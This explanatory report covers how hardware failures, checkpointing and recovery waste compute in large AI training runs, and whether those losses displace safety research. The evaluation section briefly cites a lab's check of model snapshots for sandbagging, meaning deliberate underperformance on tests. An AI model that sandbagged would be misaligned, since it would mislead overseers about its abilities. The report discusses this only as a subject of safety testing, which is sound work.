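# How infrastructure unreliability affects the safety work AI labs can afford

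## How a large training run works and what interrupts it

AI companies train large models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that specialise in the arithmetic of machine learning. One run can occupy a cluster for months, during which chips, cables and disks fail and programs crash. Because the chips work in lockstep, one fault can leave all of them idle. The companies also need accelerators, storage and engineers to study whether their models are safe, so unreliable infrastructure can affect safety work even when no single fault is dangerous. It uses up computing time and staff time, and it can introduce errors into the models and measurements that safety researchers depend on.

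### The training step

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is a long search for good values for them.

The search proceeds in steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual from Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, breaks each step into three operations. First, in the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts the next tokens. The training program compares these predictions with the actual tokens and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the predictions are poor. Next, in the backward pass, the program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Last, the optimizer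 adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment.

Each training step uses new text and starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Nobody can therefore skip a lost step or compute it out of order, and an error in one step carries into the next. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a model with 2 billion weights at Argonne National Laboratory that went through 154,391 steps and 7.77 trillion tokens, or about 50 million tokens a step.

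A large model in training doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to spread it over many. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. Hugging Face estimates that these, together with the weights and gradients, take up about 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. The H100, a widely used accelerator, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing all this takes 14 of them, before counting the activations, the intermediate values that the layers compute as text passes through. Engineers also need many chips for speed, since a handful would take far too long to get through trillions of tokens.

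Engineers divide the work in three main ways and usually combine them. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text at the same time and averages their gradients before each update. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within a layer across several chips, and each chip computes part of the multiplication. Pipeline parallelism, as *All is Not Lost* (2025) defines it, assigns each machine a stage of consecutive layers, and each machine exchanges activations with the machines that run the neighbouring stages.

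### Why one chip can stop the job

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning all copies of the model must hold the same weights at the start of every step. No copy can finish its update until the gradients from all the others have arrived. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training clusters, explains that when one process stops taking part, its peers cannot complete the step either, so they wait.

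Replacing the broken part is not enough to resume the run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, explain that standard communication software needs the full list of members at launch. If the list changes, every chip has to set up its connections again. This is why *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training the models, warns that losing one GPU may mean restarting the entire job.

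One way around this is a design that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta, in which only the copy of the model that contains the failed chip goes offline and the other copies keep training. When the missing copy is ready to return, it fetches the current weights from the others while they process the next batch. It contributes a gradient of zero for that batch, receives the other copies' gradients, and applies the same update as they do, so that all copies match again. As a result, some steps use less data than others. In tests on 256 GPUs, the team found some extra variation during training but no significant effect on the quality of the final model. They extrapolated from these tests to the full scale, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

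Partial recovery is also possible in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, RobustRL, whose answer-generating machines can keep running while the part that updates the weights recovers.

### Checkpoints and recovery

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, usually with everything needed to resume from that point. Besides the weights, Foreman's list includes the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. Without the position in the data, a resumed run could repeat or skip some text.

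Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 gigabytes for a model with 20 billion weights. Training paused for 23.6 seconds when the chips had to wait for the whole write, and for 5.4 seconds when the program copied the data to ordinary memory and then wrote it out in the background. Saving checkpoints more often slows the run but reduces the work lost in a crash.

A restart is a new launch of the job, normally from a checkpoint. A rollback is a return to an earlier state of the model. Nearly every restart after a failure includes a small rollback, because the steps since the last checkpoint are lost and the chips have to compute them again. Engineers also roll back on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after changing the training program, staff may go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit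 for bit. The paper also uses "rollback" for undoing a change to the program, a separate operation better called a code rollback.

Wan and colleagues describe a fairly fixed order for recovering from a failure. First, a person or an automated tool detects the problem and locates the faulty machine. The system then finds a replacement, rebuilds the software environment, loads the latest checkpoint and recomputes the lost steps.

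One of Foreman's cases shows part of this sequence. On the evening of 23 May 2026, a training job at Argonne logged its 37th step at 21:06:41 and then logged nothing more. No process had crashed, so the usual check that a program is still running would have found nothing wrong. The launcher relied on a cruder signal, the absence of new log entries, and shut the job down after half an hour, at 21:36:41. Two seconds later, a recovery script classed the event as a silent hang. The script normally searches the error output for the name of the bad machine, but there was no error output, so it guessed and swapped out the machine hosting the first process. The second attempt launched at 21:36:45 and had reached step 296 when the job's time slot ran out at 21:57:49.

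Detection took nearly all of the time between the hang and the relaunch. The second attempt may have succeeded because the original fault had gone away, so its success doesn't prove that the script removed the right machine.

Larger operations search for faults more carefully, though they too would rather act quickly than be certain of the cause. When a job hangs at ByteDance, the company's system compares what every machine was executing. Most machines show the same pattern. The system finds the group that the exceptions belong to and removes every machine in it. Wan and colleagues describe a hang during an evaluation step, after which the system removed six machines at once. Several days of stress tests then traced the fault to defective cores in two of them.

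Smaller projects can replace failed machines and restart training by hand. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model with 65 billion weights on 60 machines, with four more kept as spares. When a machine failed, the team swapped in a spare and relaunched from the most recent checkpoint.

*SCOUT* specifies resuming from the latest checkpoint "known to be complete and clean", which may not be the most recent one. If a fault had been damaging the weights for some time before anyone noticed, the newest checkpoints would contain the damage, and engineers would have to use an earlier one.

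### Explicit failures, implicit failures and manual restarts

Wan and colleagues sort interruptions into three classes, according to how they come to light.

An explicit failure produces an error message or exit code. If a disk fills up, for instance, the program cannot write its file, and the log records the reason.

An implicit failure gives no clear signal. The Argonne hang is a typical example. Others are slowdowns and silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without triggering an alarm.

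In a manual restart, people stop the run on purpose, typically to install a faster version of some routine. This can happen many times over months of training because the staff keep adjusting the program and the data.

The classes describe symptoms, which often don't reveal the cause. If the loss becomes "NaN" (not a number), for example, the cause may be bad data, a programming mistake or a defective chip. Restarts can make the cause harder to find. ByteDance holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure and installs them during the recovery to avoid a separate stop. One restart may therefore change both the machines and the program, and if a new fault follows, either change could be the cause. ByteDance keeps a database of these code changes so that staff can trace them later. A lab without such records would have trouble reconstructing a model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints,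 restarts, rollbacks and code changes that led to a particular version.

### Three kinds of safety work

Interpretability is the study of which patterns inside a model correspond to which concepts, and how those patterns lead to the model's behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to find out, for example, whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal state. They need access to the model's weights and to its activations, often enormous numbers of them.

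A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features", ideally ones that a person can recognise. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a suite of such tools for open models with up to 27 billion weights. Building the suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, several hundred thousand times the size of Argonne's 232-gigabyte checkpoint.

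Some of that demand may be avoidable. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, held the total amount of autoencoder training fixed and varied how many distinct activations they stored. An autoencoder with 16,000 features did almost as well on 20 million activations, replayed 64 times, as on 1.28 billion fresh ones. One with 128,000 features needed 160 million, so the savings shrink as researchers look for finer detail. Replay helps the autoencoder learn features that are already in the stored activations, but it cannot supply rare features that are missing from them.

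Reading activations from a model that spans several GPUs also requires special software. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes most existing methods as incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use of models above 10 billion weights. Activations are also specific to the exact version of the model that produced them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied small models that researchers had trained to have known quirks, and collected activations from the base model and again from every variant.

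Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an **evaluation** as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Each problem is a task, each attempt at it is a trial, and the evaluation harness is the infrastructure that runs the trials and records the results. Outcomes vary between trials, so a system that passes a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Evaluators therefore repeat trials, which uses more computing power.

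An evaluation also needs a stable snapshot, a version of the weights that does not change during the test. The snapshot can be of a partially trained model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from Anthropic's safety documentation for that model. Anthropic sampled 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one.

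The test environment also has to work. An agent that writes software needs files, tools and a machine to run its code on, and if the machine fails during a trial, a poorly designed grader may count that as the model's failure. Grading can go wrong even when the machine works. Anthropic mentions tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grader checked only one location, so a model could do the work properly and still fail.

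**Ablation runs** are training runs in which researchers change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Developers use them to choose a design before a big run, because intuition is a poor guide. For example, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) notes that training on a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though such papers seem like obviously good training text. Safety researchers can use the same method to investigate where a behaviour comes from, by retraining the model without a suspect dataset and checking whether the behaviour remains.

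Hugging Face wants these experiments to be fast, so that a team can test many ideas, and reliable enough to separate a real difference from noise. A team typically needs many small runs. It tests a change against a baseline, adopts it if it helps, and then tests the next change against the new baseline. A bad result early in that sequence can make the later comparisons misleading.

### Less safety work, or less trustworthy safety work

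One way failures could harm safety work is by reducing the amount of it. When a large run loses a day, the lab has to make up a day of computing, and it might take that from interpretability, evaluation or ablation runs. It might instead delay a product, postpone other experiments or rent more chips. You can't tell from failure logs which of these happened. You would need to know how the lab divided its research compute (the computing it uses to develop models, not to serve customers) before and after the loss. Labs publish almost nothing about that division, though they publish a fair amount about their failures.

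Failures could also make results less trustworthy without reducing the amount of work. A lab might complete every scheduled evaluation and still draw the wrong conclusion because a test machine kept failing or because nobody could say which checkpoint the tested snapshot came from. Conversely, a lab short of computing time might cancel half its evaluations and run the other half perfectly. Hardware tests, repeated runs and training records provide evidence of how far results can be trusted, and much of this can be measured directly.

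## How much computing time failures waste

Labs usually express the loss as an effective training time ratio (ETTR), the share of a job's wall-clock time spent on productive training. Some labs instead report "goodput", a term whose definition varies. Published figures for large jobs, some measured and some calculated, range from 44% to 97%, partly because reliability differs and partly because labs differ in what they count.

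### What counts as productive time

Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, trained its model Beam on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a goodput of 77.0%, meaning that 77.0% of that time went to steps that survive in the final model's history. When a crash forces the chips to repeat steps, the first attempt counts as lost time. The 21.9 days also include 1.7 days when the company was using the cluster for something else. Without those days, goodput would be about 83%.

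Goodput also leaves out the slow period after each restart, when the job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed. Reflection AI counts this loss in a different measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the training program uses. MFU was 21% in steady running but averaged 18% over all the steps. Multiplying 77% by 18/21 shows that the cluster did roughly 66% of the training it would have done in 21.9 uninterrupted days at steady speed. The figure for this run is therefore 83%, 77% or 66%, depending on the definition.

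None of these figures includes accelerators that belong to the cluster but not to the job, such as spares waiting to replace broken machines. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), a set of slides from Meta, includes them in a measure called cluster effective training time, which is the fraction of all GPU time in a cluster that goes into productive work. Idle spares lower it, and so does any period when the job can't run because too few machines are healthy. The slides give "goodput" yet another meaning. It is cluster effective training time multiplied by the number of GPUs and by two corrections for speed, so it is a number of GPUs and not a percentage.

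Ranking labs or recovery methods by their published ratios is therefore risky. According to *FailBench* (2026), no earlier study had compared recovery methods on the same cluster under the same schedule of faults. The paper proposes a test system that pairs eight recovery methods with seven ways of distributing training.

### The best checkpoint interval

A simple formula accounts for most of the lost computing time. Let d be how long training stalls while the job saves a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and R the time from a failure until training resumes. Let t be the training time between checkpoints, which the lab can choose.

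Saving costs d seconds in every t seconds, a share of d/t. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys t/2 seconds of work. Failures come every M seconds, so recomputing that work takes a share of t/(2M). Recovery takes R/M. The wasted share is therefore about

d/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The total time lost to saving and recomputing is smallest when its derivative with respect to t is zero: −d/t² + 1/(2M) = 0. This gives t = √(2dM), the Young approximation. At that interval, saving and recomputing take equal amounts of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2d/M) of computing time. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, derives the interval from first principles and notes that Young published an equivalent result in 1974.

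The table applies the formula to three cases. A mean time between failures of 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) is close to that of Meta's Llama 3 run.

| Stall d | Recovery R | Time between failures M | Best interval t | Saving | Recomputing | Recovering | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 600 s | 10,000 s | 775 s | 3.9% | 3.9% | 6.0% | about 14% |
| 5 s | 60 s | 10,000 s | 316 s | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% | about 4% |
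| 5 s | 60 s | 1,000 s | 100 s | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | about 16% |

With equally reliable hardware, faster saving and recovery cut the waste from 14% to 4%. But if failures come ten times as often, as they might on a cluster ten times the size, the waste rises to 16%. The time lost to saving and recomputing grows only with the square root of the failure rate, while the time lost to recovery grows in direct proportion to it, so slow recovery matters more as clusters grow. The exact checkpoint interval matters less. Doubling it from 775 to 1,550 seconds in the slow case would raise the waste by only about two percentage points.

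The approximation works when the average time between failures, M, is long compared with the checkpoint interval and the recovery time. It allows for at most one failure between checkpoints and ignores crashes during a save or a recovery. An appendix by Epoch AI gives a more general version for failures that arrive at random at a constant average rate. Completing t seconds of work then takes M(e^(t/M) − 1) seconds on average, plus the checkpoint stall. If t is much smaller than M, this is nearly t + t²/(2M), which matches the simple formula. If t is larger than M, the expected time grows exponentially. For example, if failures come every 18 minutes on average and checkpoints every 33, the simple formula gives 1.9 times the failure-free time and the general version gives 2.9 times, before counting recoveries.

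Real failures don't arrive at a constant rate either. During the Beam run, the job crashed again before it had returned to full speed in 19 cases, and several times a power fault made Reflection AI's entire fleet unusable.

### What large runs have lost

Meta's 2024 training run for the largest Llama 3 model is old for the field, but later papers still use it as a reference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, 419 of them unplanned. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta gives the effective training time as "higher than 90%". If so, the run lost less than 5.4 days, or less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

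Wan and colleagues collected company-wide training data from ByteDance, whose platform ran 778,135 language-model training jobs and recorded 55,365 incidents over three months.

| Class | Incidents | Share | Most common symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 39,687 | 71.7% | CUDA errors (19,968), processor overload (6,095), processor out of memory (5,567) |
| Implicit failure | 6,096 | 11.0% | Hangs (5,506), falls in speed (442), NaN values (148) |
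| Manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% | Changes to code or data |

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and CUDA errors can come from either the hardware or the user's code. The percentages are shares of incidents, not of jobs. At least 93% of the jobs had no incident, while a single long job could have more than a hundred.

The counts also don't measure how much time each kind of incident wasted. In two large production jobs, ByteDance's system took an average of 93 seconds to restart successfully after locating a CUDA error, which is a common failure. For NaN values, which are rare, it took an average of 4,289 seconds (about 71 minutes), or about 46 times as long.

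One of those jobs ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs and had an ETTR of up to 97%. ByteDance's system shortens almost every stage of recovery. It checks the machines every few seconds and detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the default timeout. It also keeps warm standbys, which are spare machines that have already installed the software and passed health checks. They stay in a low-power state until they are needed to replace a failed machine. The team estimates from past failures how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough standbys for 99% of cases, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines.

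Changes to the training program can be nearly as disruptive as faults. The ordinary procedure is to stop the job, give back all the machines and queue for new ones, which took 768 seconds in a test on 1,024 machines. ByteDance instead updates the program while keeping the same machines and software environment, which took 65 seconds. Keeping the same machines also makes any new fault easier to trace.

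The system can also save a checkpoint at every step by copying the model's state to the ordinary memory of the job's own machines while the network would otherwise be idle. This slows training by less than 0.9%. In the formula, t shrinks to a single step, so there is almost nothing to recompute.

The 97% seems to reflect infrequent interruptions as well as quick recovery. The paper lists 175 resolved incidents for this job, or about one every 12 hours, against one every 2.8 hours for Llama 3. An ETTR of 97% over three months means 2.7 lost days, or about 22 minutes per incident. If the list is complete, ByteDance did better than Meta because its run was interrupted less often, rather than because it lost less time per interruption. ETTR slipped late in the run, after engineers introduced new code for training on long texts.

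Some of the Beam run's losses were avoidable. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes from the failure to the first resumed step, so the run's 103 recoveries would have taken about 0.7 days at that rate. But the run lost about 3.3 days, excluding time when Reflection AI was using the cluster for other purposes, so most of the loss must have come from recomputed steps and recoveries much slower than the median. Reflection AI relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with better hardware checks, retuned alerts and a different checkpoint frequency, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That period lasted only 3.4 days and the company made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each one helped.

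Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the accelerators spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks, some of them for debugging the model. The accelerators therefore spent about 89% of the run (93.4% × 95.5%) on steps that Google kept. The comparable figure for Beam is 77%.

### Elastic training

Gemini 2.5 trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. Under the classic procedure, the whole job waits for a replacement machine, so each interruption would have lasted ten minutes or more. Four interruptions an hour would have wasted at least 40 minutes of every hour.

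Google avoided this with elastic training, in which the number of chips can change during the run. The chips are organised into large groups called slices. When a chip fails, the control program drops the slice containing it, reorganises the job around the remaining slices and resumes, which takes tens of seconds. Training then runs at about 97% of normal speed until the slice returns.

Elasticity cuts R in the formula from ten minutes to less than one, but slightly reduces speed during repairs. The TPUs were still not computing 6.6% of the time. Google attributes about half of that time to the reorganisations themselves and half to rare cases in which elasticity failed. The other 93.4% presumably includes periods when a slice was missing, so the loss of speed in those periods would be additional.

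Much of the work in reinforcement learning is easy to divide in this way. When Reflection AI used reinforcement learning to train Beam on about 10,500 GPUs, generating answers took roughly 80% of the job's resources. A failure there interrupts some answers, which the system restarts from the beginning on other machines while the rest of the job continues. Only about 16% of failures hit the part that updates the weights and forced a restart of the whole job. Even then, the job lost no more than two steps, because it saved a checkpoint every second step. The system resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures without human help. But when several racks went down together, the job lost about 7% of the groups of answers in one batch.

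### Clusters of 100,000 accelerators and more

Epoch AI argues that failures will not limit the size of training runs. It starts from Llama 3's failure rate, which works out to one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

The analysis also estimates how large a cluster could grow before failures arrived as fast as a checkpoint could be saved. Beyond that size, a job could hardly make progress. For Llama 3, an estimated save time of about 2.5 seconds puts the limit at around 70 million GPUs. If the GPUs store copies of the model's state in each other's memory instead, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. Larger clusters would also train larger models and have more network capacity. Allowing for both raises the limit to at least 94 billion GPUs, far more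 than anyone could build.

Epoch AI's analysis is weakest in how it treats recovery time. It finds that Llama 3 lost only 2.1% of its training time to failures and checkpoints, but this figure covers saving and recomputing and leaves out R/M, the recovery time divided by the mean time between failures. Epoch AI itself estimates that a recovery took about five minutes. Including that would add 2.8 percentage points and more than double the loss. If recovery still took five minutes, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs would spend half its time recovering, and a cluster that size has less than a two-hundredth of the 70 million GPUs in the headline calculation.

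A replacement machine can copy its state from another GPU's memory very quickly, but this shortens only part of a five-minute recovery. It doesn't speed up connecting the GPUs or running the first step after a restart. Salpekar and colleagues timed each stage of a conventional restart at Meta and found that connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program had to compile code and load data.

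The failure rate also varies. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server holds eight GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, they put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The Beam run had about the same rate as the 100,000-GPU case, and both rates are noticeably worse than Epoch AI's assumption.

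Effective training time can fall sharply when failures come more often and recoveries take longer. The job with 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training using conventional restarts. At 100,000 GPUs, a ten-minute recovery every 18 minutes would leave eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The share would be even lower after counting the steps that the job would have to recompute. According to @Scale, Meta's series of engineering conferences, start-up took longer and failures became more likely during Llama 4's pre-training on 100,000 GPUs, and effective training time fell "significantly", though @Scale gives no percentage.

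Meta addresses this with its own form of elastic training, which takes only the affected copy of the model offline. With 12 copies, Salpekar and colleagues assume that a failure stops the whole job for three minutes and that the job then runs at 11/12 of its capacity for the remaining seven minutes of the repair. Effective time is then (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives its result.) The three-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the team's one test with 98,000 GPUs, the job stalled for about three minutes when a copy failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The engineers traced half of the first stall to two flaws that they expected to fix or had already fixed, but they had not repeated the test. With the measured stalls, effective time is about 72%.

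Another approach is to have several groups of GPUs do the same work, so that the job can continue if one group fails. *SPARe* (2026) tests this in simulations of systems with more than 100,000 GPUs. In its harshest setting, where restarts accounted for most of the lost time, a job with checkpoints alone completed at most a few steps in the time that jobs with redundancy took to finish. Plain duplication roughly triples the work if everything is computed three times. The paper proposes a scheme that needs less computation, which cut training time by 40–50% compared with the best results from plain duplication.

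Epoch AI's claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. Failures don't limit the size of a run, provided that labs keep shortening recovery as their clusters grow. But a lab can waste a quarter of an expensive cluster's computing time long before failures prevent it from running anything larger.

Quirk and colleagues reach a loss of that order in a model of a cluster with 73,728 GPUs, using Meta's planning figures. They assume that each two-GPU tray fails once every 20,000 hours and that each rack has a fault that stops the whole rack once every 10,000 hours. Across the GPUs in use, a failure occurs about every 2,000 seconds. Detecting each failure takes 60 seconds, and restarting the job takes six minutes. Because the job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, each failure also loses 125 seconds of work on average. Saving a checkpoint takes 50 milliseconds. The simple formula puts the waste at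 about 27% of the job's time, nearly all of it from recovery and recomputing. In the design with the highest effective time, another 8.6% of the GPUs are idle spares, which leaves about 67% of the cluster's time for productive work. The slides' more detailed model gives 68.8% for this design and 66.0% for the worst one. A simulation agreed to within 1%, but it used the same assumptions, so it supports the calculation but not the assumed failure rates.

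Spare machines can do other work until they are needed. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) describes a Google unit of 9,216 TPUs, divided into 144 blocks. Google expects at least 130 blocks to be fully healthy for 95% of the month, so a large training job can count on that many. Customers can use the rest for research experiments, testing or serving models to users. Reflection AI gives its main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and runs lower-priority work on the other eight. When a machine in the main job fails, the scheduler can stop the lower-priority work and give its GPUs to the main job.

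## Whether the lost computing time is taken from safety work

The displacement argument holds that labs do less safety work because failures use up computing time. It needs four premises:

1. Failures destroy computing time.
2. The lab makes up the shortfall from a pool of computing that safety work also draws on.
3. Safety work has a weak claim on that pool, so it gives up more than its proportional part.
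4. Computing time limits safety work, so researchers who have less of it learn less.

Labs' published effective training time ratios (ETTR) show that labs lose computing time to failures. There is much less evidence for the other premises, which concern decisions inside companies.

### The size of the loss

A run that needs 50 days of productive training takes 55.6 days at an ETTR of 90% and 51.5 days at 97%. On 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3, the difference is about 1.6 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), that would be worth between $2.4 million and $4.7 million.

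That would be a lot of money for a small research group, but a final training run is only a small part of a lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that share for three companies. Two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns of the table show what a 10% loss on the final runs would amount to.

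| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | 10% loss, as a share of research compute | 10% loss, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.0% | $48 million |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.3% | $3.2 million |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.2% | $2.7 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research.

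These are rough estimates. Epoch AI took OpenAI's spending from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The $5 billion also depends on an assumption about how OpenAI spreads research costs over several years. MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2% if Denain and Wu leave its Hailuo video models out of the final runs.

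Failures also interrupt experiments, so the total loss is larger than the loss on the final run. If every experiment also lost 10% of its time, the total would be 10% of research compute. The true figure is probably much lower, because small jobs rarely suffer hardware failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, covering 4 million jobs. On average, jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours, and jobs on eight GPUs failed every 47.7 days. On the larger cluster, hardware failures ended only about 0.2% of jobs, while about 24% stopped because the program exited with an error.

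### Safety's share of research compute

Whether a loss of 1% matters to safety researchers depends on how much computing they have. Labs rarely publish this, but Anthropic did in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

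The closest figure for OpenAI comes from former insiders, who told journalists that its Superalignment team, created to work on controlling future AI systems, received 1–2% of the company's compute in 2023 and 2024. That share covers all compute, including what OpenAI used to serve customers. On the same basis, the $48 million loss in the table is about 0.7%, or between a third and 70% of the team's reported share.

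A small loss of computing time for the lab could therefore be a large one for a safety team, if the team had to absorb all of it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and gives ten to its final run. Because of failures, the run needs one more unit than the lab planned, and the lab takes it from its other work.

| Safety budget | Cut if all other work shares the loss equally | Cut if safety work bears all of it |
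|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 1.1% | 17% |
| 2 units | 1.1% | 50% |
| 1 unit | 1.1% | 100% |

If everyone shares the loss, safety researchers would hardly notice it. The displacement argument therefore depends mostly on how a lab distributes its losses.

### Where a lab finds the missing time

The simplest response to a slow run is to let it finish late. This delays the next project scheduled on the cluster, which could be a safety team's but is more likely to be another large training job. The lab could instead rent more chips, stop the run early or give its customers less computing capacity.

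*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides a committed stock of compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab wants more safety research, it can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Which option hurts customers less depends on how much they will gain when the lab finishes developing its most advanced models. Gan doesn't model hardware failures, but a lab that loses part of its stock to one faces a similar choice. It can cut any of the three uses, and the failure itself doesn't determine which.

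Labs also expect failures. A lab that needs 50 days of training and plans for an ETTR of 90% will book its cluster for 55.6 days. If failures then come at the expected rate, nobody has to give up computing time partway through the run. The lab could have used the extra days for something else, but it gives them up when it draws up the budget. It has to take time from work it has already scheduled only if the run goes worse than expected.

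Some labs have a shared pool of compute that they could use to make up the lost time. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, that OpenAI at the time set compute budgets every quarter, and that researchers who needed more for a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. A large run that exceeded its budget could plausibly have drawn on the same reserve, though Kahn's sources don't mention this happening.

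Unreliable hardware can even give small projects more computing time. Some labs, including Reflection AI, run lower-priority jobs on the spare machines they keep in case others fail. An interpretability experiment that can stop at short notice and resume later would suit those machines well. If hardware never failed, the main job could use the spares too, and the experiment would have to run on other machines. Reflection AI doesn't report whether it runs safety work on its spares.

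### How a failed job evicts smaller ones

On a shared cluster, a failure in one team's job can stop another team's work within minutes, without any manager deciding to stop it. Kokolis and colleagues describe how this happens at Meta.

Each group of users has a maximum number of GPUs, which depends on its project's allocation. Users submit jobs to a program called a scheduler, which ranks the jobs by priority, based on the project's allocation, how long the job has been waiting and several other factors. In practice, large jobs tend to have high priority and small ones the lowest. The scheduler must find all the GPUs a job needs before starting it.

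When a machine fails, the scheduler stops the job running on it and puts the job back in the queue. A large job with high priority goes near the front. If there aren't enough free GPUs for it, the scheduler evicts lower-priority jobs to make room. Those jobs lose whatever they have computed since their last checkpoint and have to queue again. At Meta, the scheduler can't evict any job, even one with the lowest priority, during its first two hours.

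In the worst case that Kokolis and colleagues report, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and returned to the queue 35 times. This caused 548 evictions of other jobs, which were using a little over 7,000 GPUs in total. On average, each return evicted about 16 jobs, and each evicted job was using about 13 GPUs.

The team also estimated how much computing such evictions waste. They assumed jobs save a checkpoint every hour, so an evicted job loses half an hour of work on average. By that measure, the 548 evictions wasted about 3,500 GPU-hours. Over the whole study, evictions accounted for 16% of the productive time the larger cluster lost to hardware failures.

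However, the 16% is a share of a small loss. Jobs on 2,049 to 4,096 GPUs accounted for most of it and lost 0.47% of the cluster's computing, so the total must have been below about 1%, and the part due to evictions below about 0.15%. Ordinary competition between users was a much more common reason for losing a machine. The larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day, and about 10% of jobs ended in eviction, which makes roughly 700 evictions a day from all causes, more than the 548 that the worst crash loop caused over its whole course.

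Waiting to restart may also harm an evicted user more than losing half an hour of work. Meta's clusters were fully loaded, so an evicted job could wait a long time before it ran again. The estimate of wasted computing leaves out this waiting time and fragmentation, where GPUs sit idle because too few are free together to start the next job. Kokolis and colleagues think fragmentation could have a large effect.

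None of these figures covers safety work specifically. The study sorts jobs by size, outcome and cause of failure, but not by purpose. Its most relevant finding is that more than 40% of jobs on the larger cluster used a single GPU, for development or for evaluating models. Many interpretability experiments and small safety evaluations would also be single-GPU jobs, and would be among the first to lose computing time. But the records don't show whether Meta ran any of this work on these clusters.

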